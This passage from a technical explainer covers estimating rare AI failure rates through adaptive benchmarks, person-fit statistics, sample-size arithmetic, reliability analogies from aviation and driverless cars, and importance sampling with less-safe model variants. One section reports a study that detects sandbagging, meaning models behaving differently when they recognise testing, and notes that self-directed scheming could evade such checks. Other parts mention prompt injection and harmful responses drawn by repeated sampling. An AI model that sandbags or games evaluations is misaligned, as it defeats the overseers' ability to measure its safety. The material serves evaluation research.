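This defence is sound for one-in-a-million failures, because the full benchmark almost never detects them and shortening it changes little. The defence is much weaker at a failure rate of 0.25%, where a failure is unlikely on any one item but the chance of seeing one adds up over the full benchmark. It fails in the bottom row, where the full benchmark is certain to expose the fault but an adaptive test that skips the relevant item as too easy will miss it.

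### Where the fitted curve gives out

Ability predicts the tail only if the fitted curve is accurate far from the data, where a modest error in discrimination becomes a large error in a small probability. If the deletion item's true discrimination were 70% of the fitted value, about the shortfall in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' split-half check, the assistant would delete live data in 1.5% of attempts, six times the predicted rate. If the true discrimination were 3.45, it would do so in about one in a million attempts. A tester who sees only responses to hard items cannot tell which of these values is correct.

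The shape of the curve is a bigger assumption than the size of its parameters. In the two-parameter model, an able enough examinee almost never fails an easy item, but real failures may not follow this pattern. In the earlier example, the assistant deletes the live database whenever the test and live databases share a name. The task is easy except for the unexpected shared name, and an assistant could pass every hard item in the benchmark and still make this mistake.

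Some failures may be unrelated to the main ability. Suppose every model, however safe, fails a certain item 1% of the time. The curve for this item is flat, so its discrimination and information are both zero. An adaptive test would never choose it, whatever the estimate of θ and however severe the failure.

Safety benchmarks also measure more than one ability, and models that do well on one benchmark can do badly on another. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models that did well on TruthfulQA tended to do worse on the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which tests refusal of harmful requests (correlation −0.56). Spagliardi and colleagues similarly note that a model may resist direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. An ability estimated from direct requests would then be little help in predicting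 how the model handles injected instructions.

Psychometricians met versions of these problems with human examinees long ago, and they have several remedies.

### A slip parameter

Good students sometimes get easy questions wrong through carelessness. The four-parameter model, which Barton and Lord proposed in 1981, allows for this:

P(safe) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The lower limit c is the chance that a very weak examinee passes, for instance by guessing. The upper limit d is the chance that a very strong examinee passes, so 1 − d is the chance that such an examinee slips. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) describes d as accounting for inattention and slipping in education, and for dissimulation in psychological tests. Setting c = 0 and d = 1 gives the two-parameter model, as *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim*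 (2017) explains.

A slip parameter looks like the right description of a rare failure on an easy item, but it makes information-based selection less likely to choose that item. If the deletion item has d = 0.99, every assistant fails it at least 1% of the time. The failure probability at θ = 2 then rises about fivefold, from 0.25% to about 1.2%. The information falls to a fifth of its earlier value, from 0.0055 to 0.0011, because slips add noise that doesn't depend on ability.

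It is also difficult to estimate d. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the four-parameter model to all eight of their benchmarks, and by the usual statistical criteria it never beat the two-parameter model. On several benchmarks it fitted worse than the three-parameter model. Because the three-parameter model is a special case of the four-parameter model, this can only happen if the software failed to find the best fit. They were estimating up to about 5,000 parameters from about 170 AI models. The result therefore shows only that data of this size cannot reveal slips, not that slips are absent.

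Land and Bikel had more success with the upper limit, d, though they used it for another purpose. They first estimated the models' abilities from well-behaved items, then held those estimates fixed and fitted each item separately. Of the 19,164 items fitted, 12,357 had an upper limit above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001. Because most values were near 0 or 1, they ran a sharper test, refitting each item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0 to see which version fit the responses better.

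When d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, and that answer is usually wrong. Of the 200 items that this test flagged most strongly, a panel of strong models judged 95% to be mislabeled. Safety evaluators should therefore read an item that the safest models fail before counting it as a danger, because the scoring rule may be at fault. However, detecting an upper limit near zero is far easier than telling 0.9999 from 1, which is hopeless with one response from each of 114 models.

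### Spreading the items, or aiming them at a threshold

A simpler remedy is to force some easy items into the test. Spagliardi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's items into four groups by difficulty, then built a fixed test by taking the most useful remaining item from each group in turn. The table compares this method with and without the grouping.

| Benchmark | Items used | Agreement, spread over difficulty | Agreement, no such rule |
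|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| SafetyBench | 68 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Among the benchmark samples with a clear difference, spreading the items reduced accuracy somewhat on the two shortest and improved it somewhat on three others, so this precaution against missing rare failures sacrifices little accuracy. On SimpleSafetyTests, 20 items would include about five of the easiest 25, which gives a one-in-five chance of including any particular easy item. On AIR-Bench, six items would include one or two of the easiest 1,400 or so. These rough figures ignore the preference for informative items within each group and assume that the model fails the item every time. A model that fails an easy item once in 400 attempts will usually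 pass it even when the test includes it.

Difficulty is also a poor measure of severity. An evaluator worried about deleted databases would do better to reserve places in the test for items about deleting data, whatever their difficulty. Neither safety study tried this.

Testers can also choose items to suit a particular decision. If a regulator only wants to know whether a model is above some minimum ability, the tester can choose the items that are most informative at that minimum instead of at the current estimate of the model's ability. This avoids wasting responses on measuring the exact ability of a model that is clearly good enough.

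But moving the peak of the information curve does not change its shape. If the threshold is θ = 2, the deletion item is still a hundred times less informative than the report item. The regulator could set the threshold by working backwards from an acceptable failure rate. To delete live data no more than once in a million attempts, the assistant would need an ability of about 7.2 under the formula. The most informative items would then have a difficulty of about 7.2 as well. The safest model on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark had an estimated ability of only 6.06, so a benchmark is unlikely to have items that difficult, and any answer would depend on the curve being accurate far into its tail.

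### Checking whether the responses fit

The remaining remedy is to leave item selection unchanged and check whether a model's responses make sense together. If a model passes the hardest items but fails one of the easiest, its response pattern is odd, whatever its total score. Psychometricians measure this oddness with person-fit statistics, which they use to look for cheating, guessing and fatigue.

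A common one is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams proposed in 1985. It starts from the log-likelihood of the responses,

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the fitted chance of a pass. The tester subtracts the value expected for a model of that ability and divides by the standard deviation. A large negative result means that the pattern was improbable.

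Suppose a test has ten items like the report item and ten like the deletion item, and the assistant fails just one of the easy ones. If the assistant's ability is known, l_z is about −6, so the failure stands out clearly even though it barely changes the score.

Setting the cutoff is harder. Testers used to assume that l_z follows a standard normal distribution when nothing is wrong. Snijders showed in 2001 that it does not when the tester estimates ability from the same responses, as *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) recounts. Meijer and Sijtsma, in *Methodology Review*, likewise report that the real and theoretical distributions of most person-fit statistics differ on short and medium-length tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided the problem by flagging any result below the 10th percentile of 171 genuine models, which put the cutoff at −0.87. A standard normal distribution would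 have put it at −1.28.

They used the statistic to look for sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. They told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, while in others it applied only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They tried three wordings of the instruction, with 10 or 11 runs for each combination.

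| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged, by wording | Flagged, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest category of harm | 80–100% | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 90–100% | 97% |
| Every item | 18–70% | 35% |

Person-fit is good at detecting when a model is more cautious on only some items. It usually misses a model that is more cautious everywhere, because that model looks like a safer one behaving normally. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of the runs with this general caution by comparing the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. Using both checks, they detected 94% to 97% of runs of every kind.

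These results are encouraging, but they don't directly address rare failures. The instruction made models safer than usual, so the odd responses were mostly passes on items the model would normally fail. It also changed many responses at once, whereas a rare failure may change only one. The cutoff wrongly flags 10% of genuine models, so many flags would be false alarms if few models were real offenders. The models were also following an instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model that schemes on its own might vary its responses in ways that are harder to catch.

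### Person-fit without the easy items

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran these checks on 196 HarmBench items and repeated some of them on a subsample of 100, with similar results. They did not run them on adaptively selected items, where there is strong reason to expect problems.

Each item contributes P(1 − P)[ln(P/(1 − P))]² to the variance of l. When P = 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so the item contributes nothing. A pass and a failure are then equally likely, so neither is more surprising than the other. If every item had P = 0.5, all response patterns would be equally probable and l_z would be 0 divided by 0.

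Bergstrom (1990), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, made this point about human examinees. She suggested comparing the share of correct answers with the 50% the test aims for, since a large gap means something is wrong. This comparison can expose an examinee whose behaviour changes during the test, but not a failure on an item the examinee never saw.

In practice, adaptive tests do not choose items with exactly even odds, so some signal remains. *Adapting the Person Fit Analysis* (Dünya, 2024) reviews the evidence and concludes that measures designed for fixed tests have less power in adaptive tests, which are shorter and have items that vary less in difficulty.

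*Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2000) describes one replacement, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which factories use to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. After each item, the tester adds the difference between the actual and expected score to two running totals. One total tracks runs of unexpectedly good results and resets to zero whenever it would turn negative, and the other does the same for bad results. If either total crosses a limit, the tester classifies the pattern of scores as misfitting. *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2001) reports that these procedures detected misfit better than other statistics did.

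A CUSUM is best at detecting a change partway through a test, such as when a tired examinee starts to make mistakes. An assistant that fails one easy request in 400 produces no such run of mistakes. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer also point out that reducing graded scores to pass or fail discards information and in effect shortens the test, which makes misfit harder to detect. The safety studies' pass-or-fail scoring therefore weakens this check too.

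The obvious fix is to add a fixed set of easy, high-severity items to every adaptive test and report their results separately from the ability estimate. This is an inference from the formulas above, and nobody appears to have tried it on a safety benchmark. It would restore the surprise that person-fit depends on, and it would catch an assistant that always fails one of the added items. It would be much less likely to catch failures that occur by chance. With 20 added items, a query risk of 0.25% on each, and one response per item, the chance of seeing at least one failure across the whole set is only about 5%.

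## How many ordinary samples does a rare failure require?

If each response has a 0.25% chance of failure, a tester needs about 1,200 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Seeing rarer failures takes proportionally more responses, and measuring how often a failure happens takes many more than seeing it once.

### Seeing one failure, or none

By the deployment formula, the chance of at least one failure in n independent responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a target chance C and solving for n gives

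n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For C = 95%, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/p responses.

If a tester collects n responses and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a thousand prompts with no failures, the limit is 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures per million requests.

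The 95% means that testers who follow the rule will state a false limit at most 5% of the time, not that a particular model's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below its limit.

Requiring a test with no failures can also reject models that are safer than the limit. Suppose a regulator wants proof that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ and requires three million responses without a failure. A model with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ would pass 5% of the time, as intended. A model with one-tenth that rate would pass only 74% of the time, and a developer who wanted a 95% chance of passing would need a model with a failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

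### When some failures occur

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of failures. If the tester sees x failures in n responses, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. The lower end is the rate at which x or more would have a 2.5% chance. Both come from the exact binomial distribution, so the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, even when failures are very rare. For a million responses, the intervals are:

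| Failures seen | 95% interval, failures per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The top row gives 3.7 rather than the rule of three's 3 because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. In the second row, the upper end of the interval is 220 times the lower end, so a single failure is very weak evidence about the rate.

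### The cost of measuring a rate

The usual estimate of the failure rate is the number of failures divided by n. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Here np is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. The standard error is as large as the rate when one failure is expected, and falls to 10% of the rate when 100 are expected. To halve the standard error, the tester needs four times as many responses.

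To estimate a failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 96 failures, however rare they are. This number comes from solving 1.96/√(np) = 0.2 for np, the expected number of failures.

| Failure rate, p | Responses for a 50% chance of one failure | Responses for a 95% chance of one failure | Responses to measure p to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 693 | 2,995 | 96,000 |
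| 10⁻⁶ | 693,000 | 3 million | 96 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 693 million | 3 billion | 96 billion |

The third column also gives the number of clean responses a tester needs to show that the rate is below p. Measuring the rate takes 32 times as many responses.

At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent to generate and judge each response, a clean run for a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ costs $3,000 and a measurement costs $96,000. For 10⁻⁹, they cost $3 million and $96 million. Testing an office assistant on a long task at $1 per attempt would cost a thousand times more. Importance sampling can reduce these costs, but it requires more information than a count of failures.

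### Ten thousand responses to each request

When Angell and colleagues compared one response with 10,000 on 313 harmful requests, they were using ordinary sampling on a large scale, with 3.13 million random responses per model. The requests came from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. Its judge scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The full results for the five models are:

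| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one most-probable response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in how the software picks each text fragment as well as in the number of responses, so drawing more responses may not explain the whole gap. But when Angell and colleagues changed only the number of random responses, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose steadily as they drew more.

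Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 responses per request. This can happen because the expected share of requests with at least one harmful response among n responses is the average of 1 − (1 − Q)ⁿ across requests, where Q is a request's query risk. Suppose model A has a query risk of 1% on 10% of requests, model B has a query risk of 0.1% on 60%, and neither ever fails on the rest. With one response per request, A is expected to answer 0.1% of requests harmfully and B 0.06%. With 10,000 responses per request, the shares rise to about 10% for A and 60% for B.

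Model B still has the lower failure rate. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore not a failure rate, and Qwen2.5-7B's lower share does not prove that it fails less often in ordinary use. The share matters most if people can repeat a refused request until they get an answer.

Even 10,000 responses to a request give only a rough estimate of its query risk. If all of them are safe, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. If exactly one is harmful, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴.

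### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. The aviation target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

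In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe a failure in a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

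They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear, fit a trend to the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend reached the required rate only after 23 fixes, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Extrapolating saves far too little time, even if the trend holds until the failure rate reaches the required level.

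The second is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in 10¹² inputs. But different teams can make similar mistakes, and testing whether failures are independent is as hard as measuring the system's failure rate directly. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, so two versions would fail together about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour if their failures were independent. If the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. An evaluator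 who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of a second model that monitors it relies on the same assumption of independence.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a month and a test input takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes 16 days. They thought this would rarely help with real-time control systems. Language models are easier to test in bulk because testers can run many copies in parallel, and Angell and colleagues' three million responses per model would be enough for a clean-run test for a failure rate of 10⁻⁶. But a popular model receives far more requests than one aircraft's software does, so its failure rate per request may need to be much lower.

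In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that cheap computing has made much larger simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test setup and how correctness is judged then matter more. They also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence an evaluator can collect.

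### What prior evidence can add

Evaluators usually know more about a system than its test record. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate that they set before the test and then update with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini first asked what someone with no useful prior knowledge could conclude. Let λ be the failure rate per hour and treat every value of λ as equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the updated distribution is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over that distribution gives

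P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For t = t₀ the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure justify even odds of another thousand without one. The same distribution puts 95% of the probability on failure rates below 3/t₀. This is the rule of three again, now as a direct statement about the rate, though it depends on the flat prior.

A stronger prior can support a stronger claim, but then the prior does most of the work. Littlewood and Strigini supposed that an engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. They modelled the engineer's prior as a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for unknown rates, with parameters a and b. The chance of surviving another t hours is then

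((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

With a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, this comes to 50% for t₀ = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000. The same engineer would have put the chance at 46% before the test began, so the thousand hours raised it by only four percentage points.

A developer's good record does little to justify such a prior. If n earlier products all met the requirement and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini estimate that the chance the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, far below the near-certainty needed to claim a very low failure rate. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones really did meet the requirement. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI models, since a new model may have new abilities and earlier models may not have run long enough to show whether they met the requirement.

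### Driving as a worked case

Driverless cars are a good test of this arithmetic because their operators count both miles and crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Using 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States, they answered three questions at 95% confidence.

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
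|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the rule of three, and the second uses the 96 failures derived above. For the third row they used

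n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate, λ₁ is the car's true rate, and the two numbers set the confidence and the chance of success. The gap between the rates enters as a square, so small improvements are very expensive to prove. Showing that a car with a 5% lower death rate is safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. That distance exceeds every figure in the injury and crash columns but none in the deaths column. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The benchmark is the number of crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

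| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Relative error of Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 7% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 11% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 58% |

The mileage is enough to measure the injury and airbag rates fairly well. The estimated rate of serious crashes is imprecise, since three events could easily have been one or seven, but it is clearly below the human benchmark. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the Clopper–Pearson limits for three events imply a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

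For deaths, however, 271.3 million miles is still too few. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and even a perfect record would fall just short of the 275 million miles they require. With one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. If its cars really had an 80% lower death rate, about 580 million miles would give a good chance of showing that they beat the human rate. Waymo (2026) had reported more than 220 million miles through March, which implies a pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it could reach 580 million in about another year and a half. Measuring that lower death rate to within 20% would take about 44 billion miles, or more than two centuries at the same pace.

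Results for single cities can also look stronger than they are. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it drove 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have averaged only about two serious crashes over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none.

Driving more miles does not remove errors in the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), independent work from IIHS, a US institute that insurers fund, found a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million driverless miles.

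Two features of the record limit what it can prove about a new system. Waymo's cars drove these miles on public roads without a human driver, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what test-driving could establish before release. Waymo also pools the miles from successive versions of its software, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. In a later mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini argued that the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. The same question arises whenever a developer updates a language model. Unless there are good reasons to think the new version fails no more often than the old one, the developer has to start counting failure-free responses from zero again.

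## How does importance sampling measure failures too rare to observe?

When failures are rare, almost every response a tester collects through ordinary sampling shows the model behaving well. Importance sampling instead draws responses from a variant that fails often, then corrects the failure count to match the original model. If an AI office assistant deletes live data once in 100,000 attempts, a tester can study a variant that deletes it half the time and calculate how often the original assistant would produce the same deletions.

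### Reweighting the failures

For a fixed prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the response x. With the judge h(x) as before, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the query risk is

Q = Σ p(x) h(x)

Let q(x) be the probability that the variant, known as the proposal, gives the same response. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

Q = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

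The right-hand side is an average over responses from the proposal. The tester can therefore draw n responses from the proposal and compute

Q̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The weight w corrects for the proposal's inflated failure rate. If the proposal makes a failure 50,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as 1/50,000 of a failure.

Suppose the assistant can delete the data in only one way, with probability 10⁻⁵, and the proposal raises this to 0.5. Each deletion then has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. A thousand responses should include about 500 deletions, which gives an estimate of 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁵. The relative error is about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million responses to be as precise.

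To calculate the weights, the tester runs a finished response through both models and multiplies the probabilities each model assigns to the response's tokens, or text fragments, to get p(x) and q(x). This requires access to both models' token probabilities as well as the response's text.

For any n, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to Q over many repetitions of the test, but only if q(x) is above zero for every failure the original model can produce. If the proposal can never produce some failure, the sum leaves out that failure's term, and the estimate is too low on average, however many responses the tester draws. The proposal does not have to cover safe responses, since they contribute nothing to Q.

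Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so this condition is easy to meet unless the software discards unlikely tokens. The more common problem is that the proposal can produce a particular failure but almost never does.

### The ideal proposal

The choice of proposal determines the variance of the estimate:

Var(Q̂) = (1/n) [Σ p(x)² h(x)/q(x) − Q²]

Owen (2018) points out in *Monte Carlo* that a good proposal can make an intractable problem easy, but a bad one can give infinite variance. If responses have limited length, the variance is finite under the coverage condition, but it can still be far larger than with ordinary sampling.

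The variance is zero if

q*(x) = p(x) h(x) / Q

This ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original model. Every response has the weight Q, so a single response would give the exact answer.

But the formula contains Q, the number the tester is trying to estimate. The tester could sample from q* without knowing Q by running the original model and keeping only the failures, but this is ordinary sampling, which takes 1/Q attempts per failure on average.

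Building the response one token at a time doesn't help either. At each step the tester would need the probability that the unfinished response will end in failure, and before the first token that probability is Q itself. Computing it requires summing over every possible continuation. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of just ten tokens.

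The ideal is still useful as a target. Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts:

Var(Q̂) = (Q²/n) [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the probability of failure under the proposal, and D, the chi-square divergence, measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the original mix. Making failures more common reduces the first part, but doing so by favouring one kind of failure can greatly increase D.

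### A proposal that misses most of the failures

Suppose the assistant can destroy live data in two ways. In mode A it runs a delete command on the wrong database, with probability 10⁻⁶. In mode B it overwrites the live database with an old backup, with probability 10⁻⁵. The query risk is therefore 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The tester builds a proposal under which mode A occurs half the time but mode B is no more likely than before.

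| Response | Original probability | Proposal probability | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 |
| Mode B | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Safe | 0.999989 | 0.49999 | about 2 | 500 |

A thousand responses have a 99% chance of containing no case of mode B. In that case, the tester will see about 500 failures, estimate the query risk at 10⁻⁶, and calculate a 95% interval of roughly 0.94 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.06 × 10⁻⁶. The true risk is eleven times the estimate.

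In the remaining 1% of tests, mode B usually appears once and adds 1/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 91 times too high. The estimate is unbiased only because of these rare overestimates, so unbiasedness gives little assurance to a tester who runs the test once.

The true standard error is about 10⁻⁴, roughly 3,000 times what the tester calculates. The calculated error is too small because it is based on the same responses that missed mode B. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) warn in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a variance estimated from the sample is an inherently unreliable sign that the estimate has converged.

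The proposal also barely helps in measuring the total risk. The tester would need about 8.3 million responses to get a relative error of 10%, compared with 9.1 million for ordinary sampling.

### Why effective sample size can look healthy

Testers often check the weights by calculating the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size (ESS) is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative as the actual sample. If 500 responses all have the same weight, the ESS is 500. If one weight is far larger than all the others combined, the ESS is close to 1, because the estimate depends almost entirely on one response.

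In the usual test of the two-mode assistant, all 500 or so failures are mode A and have the same weight, so the ESS of the failures is 100% of their number. The long-run ratio, however, is 1/(1 + D), and D is about 41,000 here, so the true figure is about 0.002%. If mode B appeared once, the ESS of the failures would fall from about 500 to 1.

Calculating the ESS over the whole sample, including safe responses, is no better. It is about 500 out of 1,000 whether or not mode B appears, because the safe responses have the largest weights. A high ESS is therefore weak evidence that the proposal covers every kind of failure, although a low one is a good reason to distrust an estimate.

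*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to converge on the true value as a problem becomes harder. For nearly every failure drawn from the original model, the number of responses must be far larger than the failure's probability under the ideal proposal divided by its probability under the actual one. This ratio is about 91,000 for mode B, which makes up ten elevenths of the original model's failures, and it is the same under ordinary sampling.

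Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the required number of responses is roughly e raised to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the same ratio. The rule works well when the logarithms cluster around their average, but here they take two very different values, and the rule gives only about 28,000. A tester who hasn't seen mode B can't calculate either number.

### Keeping some of the original model

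One precaution is to draw part of the sample from the original distribution. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes this "defensive mixture" for vehicles and drones. If a share λ of the sample comes from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 1/λ.

The cap prevents absurd results. Suppose the proposal had reduced the probability of mode B to 10⁻⁹. A single case among a thousand responses would then have a weight of 10,000 and give an estimated probability of 10. With half the sample drawn from the original model, the weight would be below 2. But the mixture would not have revealed mode B, which is as rare in the original model's half of the sample as it is in ordinary sampling.

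A tester who wants an upper bound therefore needs to know how the proposal changes the probability of the failures that did not appear. By the rule of three, a thousand responses without mode B show only that its probability under the proposal is below about 0.3%. If the tester could prove that the proposal makes every failure at least 1,000 times as likely, a thousand responses without any failure would put the original risk below about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Without such a proof, the bound is no better than one from ordinary sampling.

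Engineers are more likely to have this kind of knowledge. In one example from DNV, a company that assesses the safety of technical systems, a car follows another that brakes abruptly, and whether they collide depends mainly on distance and speed. DNV fits a statistical model to past tests to find the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations, then concentrates new tests near the unsafe region and calculates an upper bound on the failure probability. In simulations of adaptive cruise control and drone flight, this gave lower variance and tighter bounds than ordinary sampling. The bounds depend on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions being realistic. There is no comparable map of the ways a language model's response can go wrong.

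### A less safe variant as the proposal

Angell and colleagues, who used repeated sampling to show how many failures a single response misses, also developed an importance sampling method for language models. They use a less safe variant of the model under test as the proposal distribution. They create this variant without retraining, by shifting the model's internal activations by an adjustable amount as it runs. A stronger shift produces more failures, but it also makes the variant less like the original and the importance weights less even.

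They use two techniques to bring the proposal back towards the original:

- Mixing. The probability of each token is a weighted average of the variant's and the original's. This guarantees that the proposal can produce everything the original can.
- Switching back. The variant writes the opening of the response and the original model writes the rest. Every token after the switch has the same probability under both, so it leaves the weight unchanged. This should work best when the opening largely settles whether the response will be harmful.

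Mixing models token by token gives a much weaker bound on the importance weight than a defensive mixture of whole responses. If each token is drawn from the original model with probability one tenth, the weight can grow by a factor of up to ten per token, so the bound for a 100-token response is 10¹⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful. Switching back to the original model after a few tokens would lower the bound considerably.

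The tester still has to choose the strength of the shift, the mixing share and the switching point. Angell and colleagues adapt the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed for simulating rare events. It looks for the available proposal q with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal one, and this is the proposal that maximizes

Σ p(x) h(x) log q(x)

The unknown Q only rescales this sum, so it doesn't affect which proposal comes out best. The procedure has four steps:

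1. Generate responses to a tenth of the requests, choosing the settings at random each time.
2. Judge the responses, keep the harmful ones, and weight each by its original probability divided by its probability under the random mixture of settings.
3. For every candidate combination of settings, calculate how probable it would have made those responses. This requires no new responses.
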